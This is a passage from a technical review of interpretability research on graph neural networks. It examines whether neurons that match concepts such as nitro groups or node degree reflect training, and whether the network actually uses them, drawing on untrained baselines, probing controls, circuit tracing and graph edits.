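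In each of the other ten graphs, a star made one film with eight other actors and another with five. The eight have degree 8 and activation 1, the five have degree 5 and activation 4, and the star has degree 13 and is inactive. With a threshold of 1.5, the overlap with "at most 7" is perfect, and the activation share is 20/28 = 0.71. Averaged over all 100 graphs, the wrong formula scores 0.97.

With only odd limits on their list, Xuanyuan and colleagues would get "at most 9" here, which scores 1 if no actor has degree exactly 9. The limit of 7 they report for neuron 21 therefore depends partly on which degrees occur in the data and which limits are on the list. The neuron's activations on nodes of degree 6 to 9 would show which limit is right, because the rival formulas disagree only at those nodes.

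Correlated concepts cause the same problem. Suppose a dataset has 100 carbons that are aromatic or have at least two carbon neighbours. Of these, 96 have both properties, two are only aromatic (like the carbons next to the nitrogen in pyridine), and two only have at least two carbon neighbours (like those in cyclohexane). A neuron that perfectly detects carbons with at least two carbon neighbours has an overlap of 0.96 with "aromatic carbon". Without the four exceptions, the overlap would be 1 and no analysis of that dataset could distinguish the two concepts.

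*Probing Graph Representations* reports the same score for "benzene" as for "aromatic carbocycle" (an aromatic ring made only of carbon) in each of its six networks and two baselines. The GCN scores 98.1 on both labels, and the GIN scores 87.6. The two labels must agree on nearly every molecule in the dataset, so testing for both is effectively one test.

One remedy is to edit the graphs. In the same paper, Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski took molecules with a nitro group, replaced the group with hydrogen and compared the pooled vectors before and after. In a GCN and in GraphGPS, a graph transformer, the vectors moved in similar directions for most molecules, and a linear probe separated the originals from the edited copies with an AUC of 0.99. This rules out features that merely tend to accompany nitro groups, such as an aromatic ring elsewhere in the molecule. But the edit also removes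 three atoms, two of them oxygens, so a direction for "number of oxygens" would pass the test. Removing a carboxylic acid group, which also has three non-hydrogen atoms, including two oxygens, would show whether the direction is specific to nitro groups.

### What an untrained network already detects

If every node starts with the same constant, a first-layer GIN neuron can respond only to degree. With random weights, it might compute $\text{ReLU}(0.1(1+d)-0.6)$, which is positive exactly when the degree $d$ is greater than 5, so it detects "degree greater than 5" perfectly without any training. A network that receives degrees as input, such as those that Pertl and colleagues trained on rings, has even less to learn. Training can still move the threshold from 5 to 7 or change how the neuron affects the class scores, but a good match with some degree threshold is weak evidence that it did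 either.

The toxicity network that Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues probed is consistent with this. Degree was easiest to read at the first layer they tested, where the $R^2$ was 0.99, compared with at most 0.89 at later layers.

Atom labels make random detectors more chemical. A GIN layer with $\epsilon = 0$ counts the carbons, nitrogens and oxygens among an atom and its neighbours. Take a neuron with no constant and the random weights −0.5 for carbon, 0.3 for nitrogen and 0.6 for oxygen. On nitrobenzene it gives:

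| Atom | Carbons | Nitrogens | Oxygens | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C2–C6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| O1, O2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

The neuron matches the nitro group with a score of 1, but weights that produce this match aren't rare. If each weight is an independent random number, spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 15% of neurons have exactly the nitro mask on this molecule, or roughly ten in a layer of 64. Real layers also have constants and a second set of weights, which would change the figure. Many of these neurons would do worse on other molecules. For example, the neuron above also responds to the oxygen of phenol, though only with a value of 0.1. But MUTAG isn't a demanding test, because every molecule in it has a nitro group.

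GNN researchers have known for a decade that untrained networks produce useful vectors. In 2016, Kipf and Welling described an untrained GCN as a "powerful feature extractor" and illustrated this with the social network of a karate club. *Augmentations in Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that untrained GNNs compete with trained ones on several benchmarks, and recommends them as a standard baseline. *Fine-grained Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) finds the same for graph classification, and also that wider untrained networks do better. At 128 neurons per layer, an untrained GIN still kept up with its trained version, while an untrained GraphConv, another architecture, fell further behind its trained version.

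Some researchers use random GNNs on purpose. *Link Prediction with Untrained Message Passing Layers* (2024) uses them to predict missing edges, and relates their output to older measures that count paths between nodes. *Quality Measures for Dynamic Graph Generative Models* (2025) describes them as a way to judge how realistic generated graphs are. Others use them as controls. For example, *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* (2026) compares a pretrained GIN with a random one that has the same architecture.

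*Probing Graph Representations* again has the most direct comparison for functional groups. Akhondzadeh and his colleagues trained two message-passing networks and four graph transformers to predict an electronic property of molecules, then fitted the same linear probes to trained and untrained versions. A dash means the fit failed.

| Network | Functional groups (AUC): untrained | Trained | 3D shape ($R^2$): untrained | Trained |
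|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.905 | 0.925 | – | – |
| GIN | 0.897 | 0.799 | −0.55 | −139.4 |
| Graphormer | 0.975 | 0.965 | −0.28 | 0.42 |
| GRPE | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| GraphGPS | 0.981 | 0.971 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| TokenGT | 0.963 | 0.993 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

Training lowered the functional-group score in four of the six networks. Adding up the input features of all atoms, without any network, scored 0.844, higher than the trained GIN. One reason is that the input already records whether an atom is in a ring. The trained GIN's $R^2$ of −139 means that its probe's predictions were far less accurate than always guessing the mean, so its low functional-group score may also reflect a badly fitted probe rather than lost information.

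In the columns for 3D shape, training did raise the score substantially in Graphormer, GRPE and TokenGT, even though none of the networks received 3D coordinates as input.

Probing results for degree and substructures differ in a similar way. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graph Embeddings*, Wang, Kaddour and colleagues (2022) pretrained GINs on about 330,000 molecules with nine methods that need no labels, and probed them alongside a GIN with random weights. The table shows the probes' average squared errors, so lower is better.

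| Property | Random GIN | Best pretrained | Worst pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of an atom | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.199 |
| Number of benzene rings | 1.100 | 0.525 | 0.980 |
| Number of halogens | 1.127 | 0.298 | 1.075 |
| Number of amide groups | 16.9 | 6.6 | 16.6 |

Every pretraining method made degree harder to read from the network and these three substructures easier to count. This seems to conflict with the functional-group scores above, but those probes predicted whether a group was present, not how many there were, and the networks were trained on different tasks.

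A sum over similar neighbours grows in size with their number, whatever the sign of the weights, which may explain why the random GIN does well on degree. Wang and colleagues suggest that it does well because its starting weights are positive, but that can't be quite right, since the standard initialisation they name is symmetric around zero. When they tried other initialisation schemes, the random network's advantage disappeared. An untrained control with a single set of random weights can therefore mislead in either direction.

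### Why match scores fall during training

If many of the matches are already present in random networks, training might spoil some of them. Xuanyuan and colleagues trained networks on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary for 1 to 400 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, and searched for concepts in the last layer each time. The average match score generally fell as training went on. On Reddit-Binary, accuracy improved over the first 50 epochs while the scores fell little. After that, the scores dropped sharply while accuracy hardly changed. On MUTAG, 400 epochs gave the same test accuracy as 100 but lower scores.

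They read this as a possible trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and suggest that interpretability could be one factor in deciding how long to train. But "trade-off" doesn't describe the later epochs well, because the networks became less interpretable with almost no gain in accuracy.

Another reading is that the match score partly measures what the architecture provides before training. Neurons near the input respond to simple sums over neighbours even when their weights are random, and the listed concepts are simple properties of neighbours. Training then moves the neurons towards whatever reduces the loss, which may have no short description. On this reading, an untrained network should score about as well as one trained for a single epoch. Xuanyuan and colleagues didn't include an untrained network, so we can't tell from their data which reading is correct.

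The scoring rules might also produce a decline, because they can give higher scores to unselective neurons. Suppose the program scores a neuron 0 on every graph where it is inactive. A neuron that is active in all 100 graphs and scores 0.6 on each averages 0.6. If training makes it inactive in half of them and raises its score to 0.9 on the rest, its average drops to 0.45, even though the description now fits better on the graphs where the neuron is active.

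The neurons that the paper describes individually come from networks trained for longer than this. The MUTAG network, which contains the nitro and ring detectors, was trained for 850 epochs.

### A drug-design network with and without training

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* has the fullest set of controls. It studies SynFlowNet, a graph transformer that designs molecules by choosing purchasable ingredients and known reactions one step at a time. The model's training rewards molecules with a high drug-likeness score, which combines properties such as size and polarity. Three researchers at Montai Therapeutics posted the paper in November 2025, and a revision followed in August 2026.

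The researchers fitted linear probes for eleven properties to the 256-number pooled vectors of 32,054 molecules. Four are yes-or-no questions: whether the molecule contains boron, a halogen, an aromatic ring or a urea group. The others are drug-likeness, molecular weight, size, polarity, lipophilicity (how readily the molecule dissolves in fat), flexibility and complexity. Size is molecular weight on another scale, so only ten of the properties are distinct.

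The probes did well, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 for size, 0.59 for drug-likeness and a perfect AUC for halogens. The researchers then ran four controls:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | yes-or-no probes fall to chance (AUC 0.49 to 0.52) |
| Replace the network with standard chemical descriptors | the network leads by at most 0.036 (complexity) and trails on four properties |
| Test on unseen scaffolds (a molecule's ring systems and the links between them) | the network's scores change by at most 0.057 |
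| Replace the trained network with an untrained one | training adds at most 0.036 (flexibility) |

The descriptors were simple counts, such as the number of rings, and a fingerprint that lists the small fragments in a molecule. The researchers removed any count that would have given away the answer. The network trailed the descriptors by 0.026 on drug-likeness and 0.202 on flexibility.

On unseen scaffolds, the descriptors' score for drug-likeness fell from 0.612 to 0.568, while the network's barely changed, so the network went from trailing by 0.026 to leading by 0.019. It now led on six properties, tied on two and trailed on three. Without further tests, one could conclude from these results that SynFlowNet had learned chemistry that generalises better than fingerprints do.

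The untrained network's scores make it hard to argue that a good match shows learning. With the same architecture and random weights, SynFlowNet scored 0.581 on drug-likeness, against 0.586 after training, and it scored slightly better than the trained network on size and molecular weight. Training did change the network, since the trained SynFlowNet designs molecules with high drug-likeness and the untrained one can't, but the probes don't detect that change.

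The researchers also trained small nonlinear classifiers to recognise functional groups and other fragments, with an average AUC of about 0.95, but they didn't repeat this on the untrained network. The near-perfect result for nitro groups (0.99998) could also come from detecting positive charge, because chemical software usually writes the nitro group with a positively charged nitrogen. Nitro groups occur in 2.08% of the molecules, and the label "positive ionizable" applies to 2.26%. If that label marks positive charges, a classifier that detected only positive charge would find every nitro compound, and 92% of the molecules it flagged would contain a nitro group.

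### Halogen detectors and their stability

The revised study adds a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features, of which 64 are active per molecule on average. For each feature that mattered most to the probes, the researchers compared the 30 molecules that activated it most with 30 that didn't activate it. In one representative run, fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine each had a separate feature. Each halogen was present in all of the molecules that activated its feature most, and in 0% to 17% of those that didn't activate it. Another feature responded to boron, which was present in 90% of the first group and none of the second. One other feature was most active on molecules without a benzene ring.

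These matches are striking, but comparing only the extremes leaves out most of the data. The dataset has 92 molecules with boron, of which 27 are in the top 30. The comparison doesn't show whether the feature is active on the other 65.

The untrained control also matters more for halogens than for most concepts, because an atom's element is part of the network's input and an untrained network can easily carry it through to the pooled vector. The researchers call an autoencoder for the untrained network the obvious next test, but they haven't run it.

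Work on language models suggests that some detectors would survive. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on random transformers of many sizes. In many settings, automatic ratings of how explainable the features were came out similar to those for trained transformers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the autoencoder's feature directions or activation patterns at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In a separate test on artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The SynFlowNet autoencoder's low reconstruction error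 is therefore weak evidence that it has recovered the true features.

Another problem is that few features recur across training runs. The SynFlowNet study trained the autoencoder from five random starts and looked for each feature's closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.237, compared with 0.214 for random dictionaries. Only 2.7% of features, or about 28 of the 1,024, had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.5, which no random pair reached. About ten exceeded 0.7.

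All five runs used the same vectors from the same trained SynFlowNet, so the instability comes from the autoencoder. We don't know how much the features would vary between separately trained networks. The researchers also compare the features' directions rather than what the features respond to, and don't report whether the halogen detectors belong to the stable core. A chemist would learn more from a count of how many of the five runs contain a chlorine detector, whatever its direction.

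They also set single features to zero, rebuilt the vectors and applied the original probes again. In the strongest cases, predictions of the targeted property worsened 8 to 23 times as much as predictions of the others did on average. This shows that some features affect one probe's predictions without changing the others much. The test doesn't show that SynFlowNet relies on those features, because the researchers didn't generate new molecules from the altered vectors.

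The study has other limits, most of which are stated in the paper. The untrained network has only one set of random weights, which hardly matters for a gap of 0.005 but might for the gap of 0.036 on flexibility. The team didn't test the untrained network on unseen scaffolds. The trained network no longer exists, only its vectors, so nobody can rerun the experiments that need the network, such as those that trace its decisions back to individual atoms. In two examples from the tracing experiments, editing the highlighted atoms changed drug-likeness by only 0.015 and 0.051, and the team has not yet compared such edits with edits to random atoms.

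### Controls that a claim of detection should pass

| Control | What it can rule out | Studies that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the concept out of the graph | a different property that tends to occur with it | *Probing Graph Representations* |
| Shuffle the labels | a probe that memorises its examples | *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* |
| Use the inputs or standard descriptors without the network | information that is available without the network | *Probing Graph Representations*, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* |
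| Repeat the analysis on untrained networks | a match that the architecture supplies | *Probing Graph Representations*, Wang and colleagues, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* |
| Test on unfamiliar scaffolds | a regularity of the training molecules | *Probing Graph Representations*, Wang and colleagues, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* |
| Train the network several times | an accident of one run | Pertl and colleagues (16 or 250 seeds), Xuanyuan and colleagues (for average scores) |

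The studies with untrained controls all probed whole vectors, so the evidence for individual neurons is weaker. Xuanyuan and colleagues report no untrained control, and the neurons they name come from one network for each dataset. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also report no untrained control for their probes, and they chose the most accurate Grid-House networks, whose vectors may not be typical.

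Nobody seems to have run the neuron search on an untrained GNN, although it would take little compute. One could create 20 random copies of the MUTAG network, run the search on each, and note the highest score that any neuron reaches for the nitro formula. These scores should be compared with the highest score in the trained network, since the best of 64 neurons will score well by chance alone. If the trained network's best neuron scored 0.9 and the random copies never got past 0.6, training would explain the difference. The degree detectors on Reddit-Binary and IMDB-Binary seem the least likely to outscore their random counterparts. The nitro detectors have a better chance, provided that the test includes molecules with oxygen and nitrogen outside nitro groups.

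The network may still use a detector that fails this test. Random starting weights can produce a good degree detector, and training may then only have to adjust the output weights applied to it.

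## Does the network use the concepts that its neurons detect?

The statement that a network uses a concept, such as the nitro group, combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that a neuron's activations show which atoms belong to a nitro group. The second is that changing those activations would change the class scores. The third is that the neuron affects the scores because the molecule has a nitro group, not because of something that usually accompanies one. For example, a neuron that responds to every oxygen could be mistaken for a nitro detector and raise the mutagenic score, but the score would then depend on the number of oxygens rather than on the nitro group.

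An experiment in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* gives clear evidence that a feature contributes to the network's output. The researchers took the GraphCast feature that best matched tropical cyclones and scaled it up or down by 5%, 10% or 50% at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida. Scaling it up strengthened the forecast storm and scaling it down weakened it, while the track stayed roughly the same, except that the largest increase produced a physically impossible storm. The experiment doesn't settle whether the feature represents hurricanes. The researchers had raised the possibility that such a feature merely marks places where the air rotates strongly, and scaling that kind of feature could also strengthen a storm. Winds and pressures stayed in balance for moderate changes, which is encouraging, though the researchers note that later layers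 may have repaired the forecast.

### Measuring a neuron's contribution

Xuanyuan and colleagues use four measures for neurons in the last layer. In the formulas below, $n_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$ summed over all nodes, and $w_k^j$ is its weight for class $j$.

The simplest measure is the weight itself. It leaves out the size of the activations, so it can be misleading. A neuron with a weight of 0.1 and a pooled value of 50 adds 5 to the class score, while one with a weight of 1 and a pooled value of 2 adds only 2.

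Their importance score takes the neuron's contributions to all $r$ classes, calculates the variance, and averages it over the dataset:

$$\text{importance}(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{G \in \mathcal{D}} \text{Var}\big(w_k^1 n_k, \dots, w_k^r n_k\big)$$

With two classes, the contributions are $w^1 n$ and $w^2 n$. Each differs from their average by $(w^1 - w^2)n/2$, so the variance is

$$\frac{n^2 (w^1 - w^2)^2}{4}.$$

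| Weights for the two classes | Pooled value | Contributions | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 5 | 4 and 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 5 | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 and −0.4 | 5 | 2 and −2 | 4 |

A neuron that supports both classes equally has an importance of 0, as it should, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. In the IMDB-Binary network, some neurons that detect high degree have positive weights for both action and romance. Xuanyuan and colleagues conclude that these neurons don't help to separate the genres, but that follows only if the two weights are nearly equal. In the second row of the table, both weights are positive, yet the neuron changes the difference between the scores by 2.

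The score has two weaknesses. A neuron with the same pooled value in every graph can score high, even though a constant could replace it without changing any prediction. Large graphs also dominate the average, because the formula squares the pooled value. If a neuron has the value 1 at every user, a Reddit thread with 1,000 users counts 10,000 times as much as a thread with ten.

The correctness score is the absolute correlation between a neuron's pooled value and the network's loss, $|\text{Corr}(n_k, -\mathcal{L})|$. Because of the absolute value, a neuron most active where the network makes mistakes can score as highly as one most active where the network is right. The formula also leaves out the neuron's output weights, so a neuron with no effect on the prediction can still have a correctness of 1.

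Finally, they learn a mask for each graph, which multiplies each neuron's output by a number between 0 and 1. They adjust these numbers to make the chosen class as probable as possible. This formula favours keeping neurons that support the prediction, whereas Xuanyuan and colleagues describe the aim as finding neurons whose removal would change it. The formula also has no penalty for keeping many neurons. If three neurons add 2, 0.01 and −1 to the lead of the chosen class, the best mask keeps the first two in full, although the second hardly matters. Neurons with large contributions reach high mask values sooner, so the ranking depends on when the optimisation stops.

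### Do better detectors matter more?

Xuanyuan and colleagues compared match scores with importance and correctness in ten networks for each of MUTAG and Reddit-Binary. They left out IMDB-Binary because almost all neurons in its networks match a concept well.

The most important neurons had match scores of about 0.5. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that important neurons are harder to describe, but they did not find a negative correlation between importance and match score. Most neurons in these networks have middling scores, so the most important of several hundred would probably have middling scores too, even if importance were unrelated to match score.

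Neurons that matched a concept better tended to have higher correctness on MUTAG, but only slightly higher correctness on Reddit-Binary. This is weak evidence that the network benefits from the concepts, because a neuron could have high correctness even if the network didn't use it. For example, a neuron that is active at every carbon matches "is carbon" perfectly, and its pooled value is larger for larger molecules. If large molecules were easier to classify, this neuron would have high correctness.

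Some neurons that clearly detected a concept contributed very little to the predictions. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest deleting such neurons to make the network smaller, but leave this for future work.

### Why removing one neuron is a poor test

Erasure tests whether a neuron matters by setting its activations to zero and measuring how the output changes. Xuanyuan and colleagues found this method unreliable because GNNs have so many redundant neurons, such as the three or more nitro detectors in their MUTAG network.

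Suppose that neurons A and B both detect nitro groups, that each adds 2 to the lead of "mutagenic" over "non-mutagenic", and that the rest of the network subtracts 1.

| Neurons removed | Lead of "mutagenic" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | mutagenic |
| A | 1 | mutagenic |
| B | 1 | mutagenic |
| A and B | −1 | non-mutagenic |

The prediction changes only if both neurons are removed, so checking it after removing one neuron misses that neuron's contribution. Measuring the winning class's lead over the runner-up would reveal each contribution, because the last step in these networks is a weighted sum.

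Removing a neuron from an earlier layer can leave even the scores unchanged. Suppose A and B both have the value 1, and the next layer computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - A - B)$, which is their sum capped at 1. The result is still 1 if either neuron is removed, and 0 if both are.

Language models show the same pattern. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing the output of a unit that separates function words from content words changed next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. The paper attributes this to redundancy and recommends removing the concept's whole direction instead, which removes the concept from all the neurons that share it.

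For MUTAG, one could remove all the nitro detectors and compare the effect with that of removing random groups of equally active neurons. If removing the nitro detectors changed many more predictions, the network would depend on something they share. Replacing their activations with average values would be better than setting them to zero, because every molecule in MUTAG has a nitro group and the network has never run without that signal. A layer of 64 neurons has only 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so a computer can test them all. There are too many larger groups to test exhaustively, so one would have to select some, for example by using the match scores.

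Researchers also use activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much this method can miss when it changes one place in the network at a time and the output is a cubic polynomial of the activations. With two places, such a polynomial has ten possible terms, three of which ($xy$, $x^2y$ and $xy^2$) depend on both. If the connections compute a weighted sum plus a constant, patching one place at a time can't detect 30% of the dimensions of this class of polynomials. With five places, 40 of the 56 terms depend on more than one place, and the figure rises to 71.4%.

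### Tracing circuits with MINAR

A circuit is a small set of connected neurons that carries out a computation by itself. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) describe in *MINAR* what is, to their knowledge, the first automated search for circuits in GNNs. They studied networks that learn textbook algorithms, so the correct computation is known in advance.

Their method treats each weight between two neurons as a connection that might belong to the circuit. Testing every connection by removing it would take a separate run of the network each time. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from a pair of inputs, the original graph $G$ and a corrupted version $G'$:

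$$\text{score}(i,j) = \bigg|\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(G,G')} \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \big(z_i'^{\,v} - z_i^{\,v}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_v}{\partial \psi_j}\bigg|$$

Here $z_i^v$ and $z_i'^{\,v}$ are the activations of neuron $i$ at node $v$ in the two versions, and the derivative measures how sensitive the difference between the two outputs is to neuron $j$. He and colleagues average over the nodes to get one score per connection.

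This average can hide a connection that matters at only a few nodes. Positive and negative effects can also cancel, because the absolute value comes after the averaging. A connection with an effect of +2 at one node and −2 at another gets a score of 0.

Redundancy is a problem here too. In the capped-sum example, small changes in A or B don't affect the output when both are 1, so the derivative is zero for each. He and colleagues also use a version that averages the derivative over several steps between the corrupted and the original input. If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises during the first half of the path and then stays constant. Each neuron's average derivative is therefore 0.5, and the two get equal credit.

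To build a circuit, the program takes the connection with the highest score and adds the highest-scoring path from input to output that runs through it. It then does the same for the next connection that isn't yet in the circuit. The circuit is always connected from end to end, so it can run as a network.

### Finding the Bellman-Ford circuit

In the main experiment, a two-layer GNN learned to compute each node's shortest distance from a source node. The Bellman-Ford algorithm solves this problem by repeatedly updating every node's distance:

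$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \big(d_u + w_{uv}\big)$$

where $w_{uv}$ is the length of the edge. The network takes the minimum over neighbours instead of the sum, so it can carry out one such update per layer. The training graphs had at most six nodes, while the test graphs had up to 200. Training also included an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights to zero.

MINAR reduced the network's 18,240 connections to a circuit of ten, the smallest number that theory allows. On its own, the circuit had a test loss of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. The rest of the network had a loss of about 21,871. These results are much stronger evidence of use than a match score, because they show that the ten connections are sufficient and necessary for the task.

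The success is weaker evidence for attribution patching because ranking the connections by the size of their weights found the same ten. The L1 penalty had already removed most of the competing connections. On a denser network with 99,712 connections, trained on seven graph algorithms, ranking by weight size did worse than the other methods, but a simple measure of how sensitive the output is to each weight often beat attribution patching.

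The circuit kept shrinking long after the network had learned the task. The network was already accurate after about 1,000 epochs, when the smallest circuit that MINAR found had 73 connections. It had 31 at epoch 2,000 and ten by epoch 3,000. Longer training made this network easier to describe, whereas it lowered the match scores on MUTAG and Reddit-Binary. This difference may be partly due to the kind of penalty, because Xuanyuan and colleagues used an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely makes them exactly zero.

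When He and colleagues repeated the training from other random starts, they found circuits that did the same thing with different neurons. A neuron's number therefore identifies it only within its own network, and removing "neuron 50" from a second MUTAG network would not test any particular concept.

### A shortcut that accuracy didn't reveal

He and colleagues also trained a single network to both compute distances and decide whether a node can be reached from the source. The standard algorithm for reachability, breadth-first search, spreads a mark from each reached node to its neighbours. The network was 100% accurate on reachability, and a circuit of just 11 of its 18,432 connections was 98% accurate. Without the circuit, accuracy fell to 82%, the same as answering "reachable" for every node.

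The circuit was almost identical to the one for distances. Its reachability score was

$$-0.2927 \times (\text{distance neuron}) + 2.6463,$$

which is positive when the distance neuron is below about 9. Unreachable nodes start with a distance of 1,000 and stay far above this cut-off, so the shortcut works on the test graphs. But lengthening an edge would eventually turn "reachable" into "unreachable", even though the connections stay the same. A probe for reachability would have scored almost perfectly on this network, and removing the circuit would have confirmed that it contributes. Only the formula shows that the network relies on distance.

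MINAR's corrupted graphs keep the original nodes and edges, which limits what it can show about structural concepts. For the distance task, He and colleagues set all edge lengths to zero and swapped the starting values of the source and the other nodes. On Reddit-Binary, a first-layer neuron that depends only on degree receives the same constant from every node. Setting this constant to zero would silence the neuron and might show that it contributes to the prediction, but it wouldn't show whether a different degree would have changed the prediction.

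The same gap affects two of the seven algorithms in the denser network. Both algorithms find nodes or edges whose removal would split the graph, so the correct answers depend only on the connections. The corrupted inputs for these tasks lacked numbers that mark the order of the nodes. He and colleagues suggest that future work change the graph's structure instead.

### Swapping hidden values between graphs

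Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Enhancers for GNNs*, come closer to testing why a network makes a prediction. They write a program that computes the correct label through named steps, then look for hidden values in the network that play the same role as one of those steps.

Suppose a program gives a node the most common class among its three neighbours. In one graph the neighbours are red, red and blue, so the program's answer is red. In another graph the second neighbour is blue. Copying only that neighbour's class into the first graph gives red, blue and blue, which changes the program's answer to blue. If certain hidden values in the network represent the second neighbour's class, copying them from the network's run on the second graph into its run on the first should also change the network's answer to blue. Gao and colleagues repeat this for many pairs of graphs and search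 for the hidden values that, when copied, make the network's answers best match the program's.

The graphs are artificial, and their nodes hold text from Wikipedia entries. The language model Llama 3 turns each text into a vector, and a GCN processes the graph. For one step involving relations between nodes, the average loss was 0.058 in the best layer, equivalent to giving the expected answer a probability of about 94%, and 1.52 in the next layer. For another step, the lowest loss was 0.541, so the network probably didn't compute it exactly as the program did. In whole-graph tasks, values for the features of substructures appeared in earlier layers than values for the overall arrangement.

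These tests cover sets of hidden values rather than single neurons, but the same approach could work for a nitro detector. The program could count the nitro groups and then compare the count with a limit. Copying the detector's pooled value from the network's run on dinitrobenzene into its run on nitrobenzene should then have the same effect as changing the program's count from one to two.

### Editing the graph

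The most direct test of a structural concept is to change the structure. *LINE* (2026) reports a similar test on images, in which removing a volcano reduced the activation of a "volcano" neuron to nearly zero, although the image editor sometimes failed or left artefacts. Graph edits are exact, but they usually change several properties at once.

For the nitro group, replacing single atoms can keep the connections fixed. These four molecules have the same graph when it leaves out hydrogens and bond types:

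| Molecule | Atom attached to the ring | Its two other neighbours | Nitro group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | nitrogen | oxygen, oxygen | yes |
| Benzoic acid | carbon | oxygen, oxygen | no |
| N,N-dimethylaniline | nitrogen | carbon, carbon | no |
| Cumene | carbon | carbon, carbon | no |

Of the four molecules, a nitro detector should be active only in nitrobenzene. A neuron that responds to any oxygen would also be active in benzoic acid, and one that responds to any nitrogen would be active in dimethylaniline. Differences in degree or size can't explain the result. However, MUTAG contains only nitro compounds, so the predictions of a network trained on it may be unreliable for the other three molecules.

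Degree is harder to isolate. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(1 + d - 7)$ is active when a user has more than six neighbours. Moving a reply from a user of degree 4 to one of degree 6 pushes the second user over this threshold without changing the number of users or edges, but it also changes the first user's degree and distances within the thread. A control edit could move a reply to a user of degree 3 instead, which crosses no threshold. If both edits change the prediction equally, crossing the threshold doesn't explain the change.

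Removing an edge raises a further question, because it can mean two things in a GNN. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, distinguish deleting the edge from the graph from leaving it there and blocking its messages. In a GIN the two give the same result. In a GCN they don't, because deleting an edge changes the degrees that scale all the other messages. For a hub with 50 leaves and constant inputs, removing the edge to one leaf changes the first-layer values as follows:

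| Node | Before | Edge deleted | Messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.87 |
| Leaf at the end of that edge | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The leaf's value rises in one case and falls in the other. A test of whether a GCN neuron depends on degree should delete the edge, because blocking the messages doesn't change the degrees used for scaling.

The difference also matters in trained networks. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges by importance in two ways, by deletion and by blocking, and tested each ranking with both kinds of removal. In 10 of 11 pairings of a dataset with a GCN or an attention network, how the rankings compared depended on the kind of removal. In all nine pairings with a GIN, both kinds of removal gave the same result, as the theory predicts.

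Recent work on counterfactual explanations, which are small edits that change a prediction, already supplies many suitable edits. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) tests a network that predicts whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. Its edits changed 94.8% of the predictions, and about three quarters of the successful edits added or removed no bonds. For example, replacing one ring carbon with a nitrogen changed the prediction to "no benzene" and left a different aromatic ring in the same molecule intact.

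Among the chemically valid results, 86.4% had gained or lost a benzene ring as the new prediction implied. Every edit that led to "no benzene" had destroyed the ring. In the remaining results, the network predicted benzene for a molecule that didn't contain it, so something other than the ring was enough to produce the prediction.

On a version of MUTAG where the label depends on a benzene ring with a nitro group, *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found that deleting one well-chosen edge was enough to change every mutagenic prediction. The study didn't test changing non-mutagenic predictions to mutagenic, because building a nitro group requires new atoms as well as edges. It also warns that arbitrary edits may change a prediction just by damaging the graph.

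Neither study records what individual neurons do when the graph changes. Researchers could measure a neuron's contribution by restoring its original pooled value after editing the molecule. For example, if replacing the nitro group lowers the mutagenic score by 3 and restoring the nitro neuron's value raises it by 2, that neuron accounts for two thirds of the edit's effect. No published study seems to have made this measurement for an individual GNN neuron. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski measured how removing nitro groups changes the pooled vectors, but they didn't trace the effect through individual neurons to the prediction.

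## Can detected concepts be turned into rules that reproduce the network's predictions?

Rules built from structural concepts can reproduce most, but not all, of a small GNN's predictions. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules with and without nitro groups, the rules from a recent method, LogicXGNN, match the network's predictions about 81% of the time. Such rules are a global explanation, meaning they describe how the network treats a whole class of graphs.

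### Lists of neurons and generated graphs

The simplest global explanation is a list of concepts for each class. Xuanyuan and colleagues build it by taking every last-layer neuron with a positive weight for the class and reporting the formula that best matches the neuron, alongside an activation map. On MUTAG, the list for "mutagenic" includes nitro groups and carbon rings.

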